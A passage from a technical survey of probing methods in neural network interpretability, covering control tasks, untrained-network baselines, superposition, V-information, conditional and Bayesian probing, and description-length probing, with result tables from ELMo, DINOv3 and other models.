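Held-out sentences share many words with the training sentences, so a probe could learn that "table" is usually a noun by recognising the word, without using any grammatical information in the activation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise this way. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

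The activations came from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, Hewitt and Liang also ran ELMo's initial word vectors through an untrained network.

| Probe | Activations | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
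| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on part of speech, but it is far better at memorising. Accuracy alone also gives an incomplete comparison between layers. Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate than probes on layer 2, but this may be because words are easier to identify in layer 1. Probes on layer 2 are barely more accurate than probes on the untrained network, but they depend less on recognising individual words.

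The two kinds of probe also made different errors. The nonlinear probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the nonlinear probe itself combined one sign that the word was a name with another that it was plural. If so, the error arose in the probe, and it would be wrong to say that ELMo misrepresented the word.

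*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on a control task. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags and so looked unselective, but other tests suggested the opposite. As with the coin tosses, an activation that identifies a word carries complete information about that word's random tag, so a control task measures only how easily a particular probe can use that information. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), discussed below, compares real and control tasks by code length instead of accuracy.

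Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to detect other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier activations work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control.

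### Random features and untrained networks

A probe can also pass these tests because the network's design makes a property easy to read, whatever the network has learned. Suppose a layer computes many random functions of its input, such as waves with random directions and frequencies. With enough of them, some weighted sum will come close to almost any smooth property, much as a sum of sine waves can approximate a curve. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a bound on how many random features are enough:

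d = kK²R² / (εδ)

Here k is the number of properties, K limits the size of each feature, R measures how complex the properties are, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the chance of failure. Halving the acceptable error doubles the number of features needed, and doubling the complexity quadruples it. The result also applies to held-out inputs, so Cover's remedy does not help.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested whether this matters at realistic sizes by simulating inputs that depend on two hidden numbers. They passed each pair of numbers through 256 fixed random waves and then through a small network whose width ranged from 4 to 1,024. They trained some networks to make the two numbers linearly readable and left others at their random starting weights. Once the width reached about 100, a linear probe recovered the two numbers equally well from the trained and untrained networks.

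Three further measurements can help tell such networks apart. Reverse predictivity measures how much of the variation in the activations the properties explain. Suppose an activation has 100 components of equal variance, two of which copy the two properties while the other 98 are uncorrelated with them. A linear probe recovers both properties perfectly, but the properties explain only 2 per cent of the variation. Spectral concentration measures how well linear functions of the properties predict the activations' values along the directions in which the activations vary most. Transfer measures whether a probe trained under one set of conditions works under another, which in the simulation meant more extreme values of the two numbers.

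The table gives the results at a width of 1,024. A score of 1 is perfect on every measure.

| Network | Ordinary probe | Reverse predictivity | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without the penalty | 1.00 | 0.79 | about 1 | 0.996 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Reverse predictivity separates the networks best at this width. Transfer does so mainly in narrower networks.

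Kutluozen and colleagues then studied six vision transformers (networks that process images), three of which were different sizes of Meta's DINOv3. They generated scenes with four people and two animals, drew each scene in two styles, and probed for the 12 coordinates of the figures' positions. They compared each network with an untrained network of the same design.

| Measure | Six trained networks | Untrained copies |
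|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.86–0.91 | 0.45–0.74 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.17–0.26 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Reverse predictivity as a share of its maximum | 0.26–0.38 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.21–0.27 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Transfer between styles (correlation) | 0.26–0.48 | 0.02–0.31 |

The maximum in the third row is the most that any 12 properties could explain, given how the activations vary. Training added something that random features lack, but positions account for only a modest part of what the activations contain. Among the DINOv3 models, probes did better on larger ones, even though positions explained less of the variation in their activations.

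Probes on untrained networks decode some properties well and others badly. In a simpler set of pictures, a probe on untrained DINOv3 could read the position and size of a face about as well as a probe on the trained model, but the probe on the untrained model mostly failed on the shape of the eyes and mouth. For ResNet-50, an older design, a probe scored higher on the 12 coordinates with the untrained copy (0.95) than with the trained one (0.93). Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their main comparison because its untrained copy lacked calibrated normalisation settings.

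A high reverse predictivity score does not show learning. On two standard collections of simple pictures, untrained DINOv3 scored much higher than the trained model. In pictures of a single object on a plain background, properties such as position and colour explain much of the variation in the pixels, and a random network can preserve that variation. A property with a low score may still be important, since later layers could depend heavily on a direction with little variance.

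Reverse predictivity also depends on scale, as binned information does. Multiplying the two useful numbers in the example above by ten raises reverse predictivity from 2 to 67 per cent, even if the next layer's weights compensate. The effect was small for DINOv3, where giving every number in the activation the same variance changed the result by less than 0.01.

In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) found that linear probes decoded drug-likeness, a score based on a molecule's chemical properties, almost as well from an untrained network as from a trained one. The trained network designs molecules by choosing chemical reactions step by step, and was trained with rewards for drug-likeness. A probe explained 0.586 of the variance in drug-likeness from its activations and 0.581 from those of an untrained network with the same design. Across eleven properties,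 training never improved the result by more than 0.036. Probes with shuffled labels scored at chance, so that control did not reveal how little difference training made.

The comparison used only one set of random starting weights, though a difference of 0.005 is unlikely to become important with others. The network designs high-scoring molecules only after training, so training did change it, but these probes could not detect what had changed.

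An untrained baseline can also support a positive claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares a pretrained model with 100 copies that keep its initial word vectors but have random weights in the later layers. Information about location could already be decoded from the word vectors. The random layers made it harder to decode, while the trained layers made it slightly easier. By the last layers, the trained model's decoding performance was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random copies.

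These baselines test whether training made a property easier to decode. They do not settle whether the trained network represents the property, because training could have recruited, in the sense of Dretske's later theory, information that was already decodable at random initialization. But if a probe does equally well on an untrained copy, its success is no evidence of such recruitment.

### When superposition hides a property

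A linear probe can also miss a property that the network encodes linearly. This can happen under superposition, in which a network stores more features than its activation has dimensions. Suppose a single unit stores two features, adding 1 when the first is present and 2 when the second is present. The unit's value is then 1 or 3 when the first feature is present and 0 or 2 when it is absent. A linear probe on this unit can't detect the first feature because no single threshold separates those two pairs of values.

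| First feature | Second feature | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0 |
| Present | Absent | 1 |
| Absent | Present | 2 |
| Present | Present | 3 |

If one feature adds 1 to a unit's value and a second adds 2, starting from 0, the encoding is linear and the value determines both features exactly. A linear probe can detect the second feature by checking whether the value is above 1.5. But the first feature is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2, so no single threshold detects it. If the four values are equally common, the best linear probe for the first feature is right three times out of four.

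Linear probes can detect every feature in some cases of superposition, such as when three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane and at most one is present at a time. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation.

### Why a transformer might need linear directions

Linear probes may also succeed because transformers use linear maps to extract information from their own activations. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, point out that the output layer scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the final activation's components. Attention heads also pass information between positions through linear maps. To affect the output through such a map, a property must change the relevant weighted sum in the same way in every context.

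They state this as a theorem. If a linear map reads a property f from the activation h(c) in context c, its output is

o(c) = w · h(c)

for some fixed vector w. Two contexts that give the same output can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so the information that this map reads about f lies in a subspace that does not depend on the context. This is correct, but the definition of the properties that the theorem covers already requires them to be linearly decodable. The theorem therefore describes what follows if a network reads a property linearly, and does not show that it reads every property that way.

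An experiment by Saurez and colleagues gives the argument some independent support. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear output layer in place of the usual linear one. The network reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 per cent. In some runs with other random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs. A nonlinear output layer evidently allows solutions that a linear probe cannot decode.

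They also tested directions not fitted to labelled examples. For instance, they subtracted the average activation for five country names from the activation for "France", and used the result to recognise phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama-3-8B, the best attention head chose the right country 83 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. This method trains no probe, so the result cannot be due to a probe memorising examples. However, reporting the best of many heads makes the result look somewhat stronger.

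Wang and colleagues measured how sensitive a model's next-token loss was during training to the directions that linear probes find for real properties, and compared this with its sensitivity to the directions found for control tasks. After the first few dozen training steps, the loss was more sensitive to the real-property directions in 90 per cent of measurements on Pythia-1B. These directions were therefore not arbitrary with respect to the training loss, though this is weaker evidence than an intervention that changes the model's behaviour.

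The architectural argument is strongest for the output layer. The middle of a transformer also contains nonlinear steps, so a later layer can use a property that no linear probe can read. In the noun example, two ReLU units in the next layer are enough:

ReLU(unit 1 + unit 2) − 2 × ReLU(unit 1 + unit 2 − 1)

This equals 1 when exactly one of the original units is on and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU unit starts with a weighted sum, but the layer as a whole is not linear. Attention heads also multiply activations together to determine which positions they read from, and Saurez and colleagues accept that their result may not extend to this step.

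### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In their survey of it, Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak form, in which some do. As counterexamples to the strong form, they report that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle and that several models arrange numbers in a spiral. The weak form is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample was not one of the features they meant.

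The circle also shows that a linear probe does not establish the shape of a representation. A straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the rest, so a linear probe could identify every day perfectly even though the days are not ordered from Monday to Sunday along a single direction. A linear probe restricted to the plane of the circle could not separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days.

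It is unclear why some properties become linear and others do not. Lee and colleagues describe evidence that the relation between countries and their capitals is linear in models whose training text often mentions the pairs together, while relations with rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives, are not. Theory also does not yet explain why experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, since the mathematical arguments for linear directions that Lee and colleagues review apply to the last layer.

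Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one property at a time, in a specified model, layer and dataset. They define a property as linearly represented if some linear map predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. They treat the claim that the model uses the property as separate, to be tested by intervention. Their definition of linear representation does not mention training, so the untrained copy of ResNet-50 would count as representing the figures' positions at any tolerance that the trained model meets.

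## Usable information and the choice of decoder

Mutual information puts no limit on the decoder, while a linear probe can only compute weighted sums. V-information covers both cases. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* to measure how much an activation helps an observer with limited abilities make predictions. V is the set of decoders that observer can use, so the same activation can provide one bit with one set and none with another.

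### The lowest loss within a family

A decoder f takes an activation h and gives a probability f[h](z) to each value z of a property Z. It can also make a prediction without any activation, written f[∅](z). For a family V of decoders, such as all linear probes, the V-entropy and the conditional V-entropy are

H_V(Z) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](z)]
H_V(Z|h) = inf E[−log₂ f[h](z)]

Here E is the average over inputs, and inf is the lowest value that decoders in V can reach or approach. V-information is the drop in the best possible loss when the decoder receives the activation:

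I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)

In the earlier example with two units, the last word is a noun exactly when only one of them is on. Without the activation, the best prediction is a 50% chance of a noun, which gives a loss of 1 bit. An unrestricted decoder can reduce the loss to zero, a gain of 1 bit. The V-information for linear probes is zero. A linear probe can classify three of the four combinations correctly, but its score for the fourth is then wrong by as much as its other three scores are right in total. The loss from that mistake outweighs the gains, so 50% remains the best prediction. When a later layer adds the third unit, which is on when both of the others are, linear probes can get as close to zero loss as we like, so the V-information rises to 1 bit.

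Xu and colleagues require that a decoder family V include decoders that ignore the activation. If a decoder in V makes some prediction for one activation, V must also contain a decoder that makes that prediction for every activation. Linear probes meet this condition because we can set their weights to zero. The condition ensures that V-information is never negative, and that it is zero when the property is independent of the activation.

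Two familiar measures are special cases of V-information. If V contains every possible decoder, V-information equals mutual information. For a numerical property, suppose each decoder predicts a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½ and a mean that is a linear function of the activation. With natural logarithms, its loss is the squared error plus a constant. Without the activation, the best decoder predicts the property's average, and its mean squared error is the property's variance. V-information is therefore the amount of variance that linear regression explains. The score of 0.586 for drug-likeness reported earlier is in effect an estimate of V-information divided by the variance of drug-likeness.

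V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that depends on the complexity of the decoder family. For linear decoders of bounded size, quadrupling the amount of data halves this bound.

The same approach gives a figure for a single activation. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, use this pointwise version, which compares the probability that the best decoder gives to the correct label with the activation and without it:

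log₂ f′[h](z) − log₂ f[∅](z)

Suppose the best linear probe gives the correct label, "noun", a probability of 0.5 without an activation and 0.2 when it receives BERT's vector for "waltzes". The vector then provides −1.32 bits of usable information about the label, which means it makes the probe's prediction worse. This error depends on both the vector and the probe, since a better probe might classify the same vector correctly.

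### Encrypted messages and the retina

Encryption shows how usable information differs from mutual information. When a message is encrypted with RSA, a standard method whose encryption key is public, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the message from the encrypted text. Both versions therefore carry the same mutual information about the message's topic. But as Xu and colleagues point out, ordinary language-processing programs can predict the topic only from the readable version. If V is the set of such programs, decryption raises the V-information about the topic from about zero to a substantial amount.

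Processing can increase V-information without violating the data-processing inequality, which is a theorem about mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. V-information can therefore measure how much more usable a network's layers make information, which mutual information cannot do.

The visual system does similar work. Linear decoders can extract far more about an object's identity from the inferotemporal cortex than from the retina, which is several stages earlier. Baker and colleagues note that a sufficiently specialised decoder could read object identity from the retina, and that the rest of a person's brain contains one. On this view, a person's retina might represent objects for that person but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power, just as an encrypted file represents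 its contents only for someone who has the key.

V-information also depends on direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard, so for decoders with limited computing power, the primes provide far more usable information about the product than the product does about them. This asymmetry does not fully answer Yetman's complaint that mutual information is symmetric although representation is not, because usable information can be greater in the wrong direction. In the layer with two units, linear decoders get no information from the activation about whether the last word is a noun. They get 1 bit in the other direction, because knowing whether the word is a noun narrows four equally likely combinations of the units to two, but we would not conclude that the part of speech represents the activation.

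### Information beyond a baseline

Researchers often measure what a network adds to its initial word vectors by probing both a later layer and the word vectors, then subtracting the word vectors' score from the later layer's. This can hide what the later layer contributes. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, and the word vector determines the part of speech for 90 per cent of words but gives no information about the rest, which are also equally often nouns and verbs. Suppose also that a later layer encodes the part of speech for only those ambiguous words. The word vectors then provide 0.9 bits and the later layer 0.1, so subtraction gives −0.8 bits, even though the later layer supplies the 0.1 bits that the word vectors lack.

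Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this problem by giving the word vector B to both probes. One probe receives B and the activation, and the other receives B and a row of zeros. The difference in their losses estimates

I_V(h→Z|B) = H_V(Z|B) − H_V(Z|B,h)

In the example, this gives 0.1 bits. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to compare the two methods on ELMo. The figures below are in bits.

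| Property | Layer 1, by subtraction | Layer 2, by subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (detailed tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

For part of speech, giving both probes the word vector shrinks the gap between the layers by at least half. This largely supports Hewitt and Liang's explanation that layer 1 has an advantage because words are easier to identify there.

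RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers above its word vectors, showed a similar pattern. Measured by subtraction, usable information about part of speech seemed to fade in the deeper layers. Conditional probing showed that the information already available in the word vectors faded, while the information from context lasted much longer. Context matters for a word such as "waltzes", which can be a noun or a verb. For names of people and places and for the sentiment of a sentence, conditioning on the word vectors did not change the trend across layers.

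One limitation is that a conditional probe receives the word vector directly, while the network's later layers receive only the activation. Some of the information the probe extracts might require both, so those layers might be unable to extract it.

### Limiting the data instead of the decoder

A restricted family of decoders can still be too powerful if there are few inputs. If the 1,024 prompts discussed earlier are the only possible inputs, the linear V-information about their coin tosses is the full 1 bit, because a linear probe can fit all the labels. The definition doesn't limit how much the decoder can learn about the labels beforehand.

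Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the data instead. They imagine a learner that starts with a prior, meaning a set of initial probabilities over possible decoders, and updates it on N labelled examples, d_N. Bayesian mutual information is the difference between the learner's expected loss without the activation and with it:

I(h→Z|d_N) = H(Z|d_N) − H(Z|h,d_N)

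Each H is the average loss of the learner's updated predictions under the true frequencies. A learner given the coin tosses for only ten of the 1,024 prompts can at best memorize those ten, so this measure is close to zero.

Bayesian mutual information can rise with processing, as V-information can, but it can also be negative, which V-information cannot. Suppose a learner wrongly expects two independent fair coins to match two thirds of the time. Before seeing the first coin, the learner has an expected loss of 1 bit on the second. After seeing it, the learner gives a probability of 2/3 to a match and 1/3 to a mismatch, and the expected loss rises to 1.085 bits, so the first coin provides −0.085 bits of information about the second. With unlimited data and under suitable conditions, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information if the learner's possible decoders include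 the correct one, and V-information otherwise.

Pimentel and Cotterell plotted learning curves for four languages by training probes on amounts of data ranging from one example to the whole dataset. Their probes were linear or had one or two hidden layers, and they approximated the Bayesian learner with a single best set of weights. For part of speech in English, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, made information available fastest. Random word vectors slowly caught up with fastText's learned ones, as expected if both identify the word. For grammatical relations, BERT and its relatives provided negative information when there was little data, because the probes overfitted their long vectors, but fastText's vectors did not have this problem.

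This measure reflects how easily someone could learn to read a layer, which matters when developers freeze a network and train a new output layer on a small dataset. It is less relevant to the network's existing later layers, which have already learned from a lot of data. The result also depends on the learner's prior, so a researcher who doesn't fix a decoder must still choose a learner.

### Comparing layers and comparing readers

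The choice of family also affects claims that two networks have similar representations, because layers that look different under one family can look almost identical under another. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, measure how well maps in a family V can predict one layer's activations from another's, in both directions, and use the lower score as the similarity. In all 12,459 of their comparisons between layers, drawn from 58 trained vision models, similarity rose when the family grew from rotations and reflections to include changes of scale, and rose again when it grew to all linear maps with an added constant.

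Almudévar and Ortega also tested whether a layer from one network could replace a layer from another. They trained a simple map from the replacement layer to the original and fed its output into the original network's later layers, which stayed fixed. This often worked much better in one direction than the other, since a layer that retains more information can replace one that has discarded details, but the reverse replacement may lack details that the later layers need. Two layers could also be interchangeable for a task yet differ greatly in the other information they contained.

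CKA, a standard similarity score, closely followed Almudévar and Ortega's measure for rotations with a change of scale (R² = 0.94), so a researcher who reports CKA has in effect chosen a family of decoders, V. Almudévar and Ortega see the need to choose V as a design freedom. It is more of a problem for someone who wants to know whether two models are converging on the same representation of the world, because the answer for the same two models can change with V.

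If representation requires V-information, whether a state represents something depends on a decoder, and different researchers may choose different ones. de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, accept this dependence and, unlike Dretske, deny that information exists objectively without a receiver. In a thermostat, for example, a current in the wire might switch the heater on. With a different heater, each pulse might toggle it on or off, or only the timing of the pulses might matter. Measuring the current would not tell us which message the wire carries.

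But a fact can be relative to something without being a matter of opinion. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people, and both are facts about chocolate. Frey and Ethayarajh's study of product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, shows that usable information can likewise depend on the reader without depending on what a researcher would like it to be. They had one language model decide whether to select each product, and trained others to predict its decision from the listing. After the release of ChatGPT, new listings contained 0.143 bits more usable information about these decisions for the models, while a study of human readers found little or no change in what people could use.

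Usable information is relative to a decoder, but this doesn't settle which decoder we should mean when we say simply that a layer represents part of speech. De-Wit and colleagues observe that neuroscientists often treat themselves as the receiver of a brain signal, when they should ask what the rest of the brain can do with it. Similarly, when we explain BERT's mistake about "waltzes", the relevant receiver is inside BERT.

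### Linear maps, feasible computations and the layers that follow

Allowing all linear maps as decoders is convenient because linear probes take little compute to train, and it suits the final layer of a language model, which computes a linear map before the softmax. For other layers, the choice is hard to justify as a description of the network, because later layers can use properties that no linear probe can read. Baker and colleagues add that linear decoding may be too restrictive for brains, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, and also too permissive, because each neuron connects to only some of the others.

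If V includes every feasible computation, usable information is nearly as permissive as mutual information. A decoder could run SIPIT, the algorithm that recovers a prompt from one layer's vectors, and then compute properties of the text, such as the part of speech of the third word or the number of vowels. Almost every layer, trained or not, would therefore have usable information about almost every property that we can compute from the prompt.

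It would still exclude some properties, such as the topic of a securely encrypted message in the prompt. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a simple program can produce output that looks random to any observer who has realistic computing power and lacks the program's secret starting value. These exclusions are objective but remove very few of the properties that interpretability researchers would hesitate to attribute to a layer.

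The remaining choice of decoder is the network's own later layers. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same design as the component that receives the activation. They built probes in the form of attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that combine information from several words, and used them to recover a sentence's syntax tree, which records which word depends on which. English sentences contained an estimated 31.2 bits about their trees, and the probes extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT but much less from an untrained network. A more constrained probe, like those in some earlier research, extracted only 23 bits.

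Pimentel and colleagues trained new weights for these probes on syntax trees. They found that none of BERT's own attention heads produced a pattern that closely resembled the trees. Several heads might each use part of the information. But the trained probes show only what a head of this design could extract, which may be far more than BERT's heads do extract.

A stricter version keeps the network's own weights. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, did this with a model that answers questions about images. An image encoder produces a set of vectors, and a language model reads them along with a question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" They calculated how the language model's output changes with small changes to the image vectors, and averaged the result over a few images to get a linear map. The table compares this map with an ordinary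 linear probe and with the full model, each choosing among four possible answers. Both linear methods used 16 example images per setting.

| Decoder | Colour | Material | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained linear probe | 55.0% | 63.6% | 86.8% |
| Linear version of the later layers | 72.5% | 78.9% | 78.7% |
| The model's own later layers | 90.0% | 89.5% | 82.3% |

The trained probe missed much of the colour information that the model could extract, probably in part because it had so few examples. For object names, the probe did better than the model. A linear probe can therefore underestimate what the later layers extract from the same image vectors about one property and overestimate it for another.

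Using the actual layers largely determines the decoder, but the researcher still has some choices to make. The language model uses colour information when the question is about colour and material information when it is about material, so the layers act as a different decoder for each question. The researcher also has to decide whether to consider the next layer, a single attention head or everything up to the output. And most networks do not output the property in question. BERT classifies a sentence as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", so the researcher has to decide how to relate those outputs to properties such as "noun" and "verb". These choices are narrower than a free choice of decoder, and we can base them on the behaviour we want to explain.

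### Equal information, unequal errors

The difference between what a component could extract and what it does extract is greatest in an example from *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu 2026). Two systems, A and B, have to learn a rule for responding to a digit x, which is 0 or 1. The correct response is x if a hidden bit θ is 0, and the opposite digit if θ is 1. Both systems see an example, work out θ from it and store θ in an internal register. System A then applies the rule correctly, but system B always answers x, whatever is in its register.

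| θ | x | Correct answer | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the two values of θ are equally likely, each register has 1 bit of V-information about θ under any family that includes both the correct decoder and a decoder that gives each value a probability of 1/2 without the register. Yet A never makes a mistake, and B is wrong half of the time.

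System B is artificial, but ruling it out would mean requiring that a system use what it stores, and V-information for a shared family does not measure whether it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) reports a less artificial case. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people classify the object.

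We could distinguish A from B with a decoder family based on each system's actual later stages. Suppose x is always 0 and we allow only decoders that predict θ from the system's final answer. A's answer always equals θ, which gives 1 bit, and B's answer is always 0, which gives none. If we kept the design of the later stages but retrained their weights, we would miss the difference, because B's later stages could learn to read the register. Wu cautions that B's failure does not by itself justify restricting its decoders in this way, so anyone who does has to say so.

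Even this version can give the wrong answer in a real network, because the later layers receive the whole activation. In picture captions, for example, most nouns follow an article, so a network's output might let us predict whether a word is a noun only because the later layers respond to the article. To find out which of these two properties the later layers depend on, a researcher has to change one in the activation and leave the other unchanged.

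## Description length and thresholds for representation

A linear probe can fit the coin tosses for all 1,024 prompts discussed earlier, so the linear V-information about them is a full bit. But the probe can fit them only by storing them in its weights. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov proposed a method that counts what the probe stores toward the description length.

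### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Imagine a sender who has a set of activations with their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already have the same probe p, the labels z₁ to zₙ cost

−Σ log₂ p(zᵢ|hᵢ)

This is the probe's cross-entropy loss, summed over all the labels. But the receiver does not start with the trained probe, so the sender has to send that too.

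In a two-part code, the sender transmits the probe's weights θ and then the labels:

L = −log₂[α(θ) δᵐ] − Σ log₂ p_θ(zᵢ|hᵢ)

Here m is the number of weights and δ is the precision to which both sides round them. The prior α, which both sides agree on in advance, gives the probability of different weights before training. Improbable weights take more bits to encode.

Rounding every weight equally wastes bits on digits that hardly affect the predictions. A variational code therefore uses a probability distribution β over weights instead of a single set:

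L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(zᵢ|hᵢ)]

E is the average over weights drawn from β, and KL(β‖α) measures in bits how far β departs from the prior. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions can stay close to the prior, so it adds few bits.

An online code never transmits the weights. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

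L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θⱼ(labels in block j+1 | their activations)

The probe has weights θⱼ after j blocks. The code is short if the probe can learn the labels from few examples.

Suppose four nouns all have activations in region A, and four verbs all have activations in region B. Without the activations, the eight labels take 8 bits to encode. For each region, our probe counts the labels in its training data and gives a label the probability (count of that label + 1) / (count of all labels + 2). We retrain it after every label. The noun labels then take the following numbers of bits:

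| Noun | Probability the probe gives to "noun" | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| Second | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| Third | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Fourth | 4/5 | 0.32 |

The noun labels and the verb labels each take 2.32 bits, for a total of 4.64 bits. With 100 nouns and 100 verbs, the total would be 13.3 bits instead of 200, because the probe has to learn the rule only once. If each region instead contained two nouns and two verbs, the eight labels would take 9.81 bits, which is more than they take without a probe.

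### Real and random labels in ELMo

Voita and Titov applied these codes to ELMo, using the control task described earlier, in which each distinct word has a randomly chosen tag. The training set had about 950,000 labels of 45 kinds, and the probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors, which do not depend on context. Code lengths are in kilobits, and a uniform code would need about 5,100.

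| Layer | Labels | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Part of speech | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Random tags | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Part of speech | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Random tags | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Part of speech | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Random tags | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. A word's random tag is always the same, whereas its part of speech can depend on context. But the probe had to memorise the random tags word by word, which made the code longer. Training with the variational code also removes units the probe does not need. At layer 0, it left 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for part of speech, and 214 and 137 for the random tags.

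Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the wrong task in eight, while code length was always shorter for part of speech. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy but not by code length.

However, code length depends on the amount of data, and with enough text the result at layer 0 would probably reverse. Once the probe had learned every word's random tag, further random tags would add almost nothing to the code, but words whose part of speech depends on context would keep adding bits. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found a similar reversal between layers. Of ELMo's three layers, the word vectors gave the shortest code for part of speech with 461 examples. With 474,838 examples they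 gave the longest, about 75 per cent longer than the code for layer 1.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. This experiment used a larger set of texts, so the code lengths differ from those above. The table gives variational code lengths in kilobits.

| Property | Word vectors | Layer 1, random weights | Layer 1, trained |
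|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 483 | 273 | 209 |
| Type of phrase | 1,181 | 877 | 603 |
| Grammatical relation | 158 | 103 | 80 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 57.4 | 54.5 | 50.3 |

Training shortened every code at layer 1. But for part of speech, the random layer achieved about three quarters of the trained layer's saving over the word vectors, presumably because even random weights mix in information about neighbouring words. The effect of training was also visible in accuracy, as the probe's error rate fell from 4.3 per cent of words with the random layer to 2.2 per cent with the trained one.

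### Epiplexity

A total code length does not show how much of the cost comes from learning a rule and how much from labels that the rule fails to predict. Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026, separates the two. It measures the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, take the one that minimises

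|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X. The length of this program is the data's epiplexity. The second term, the cost of the data under the best program, is its time-bounded entropy.

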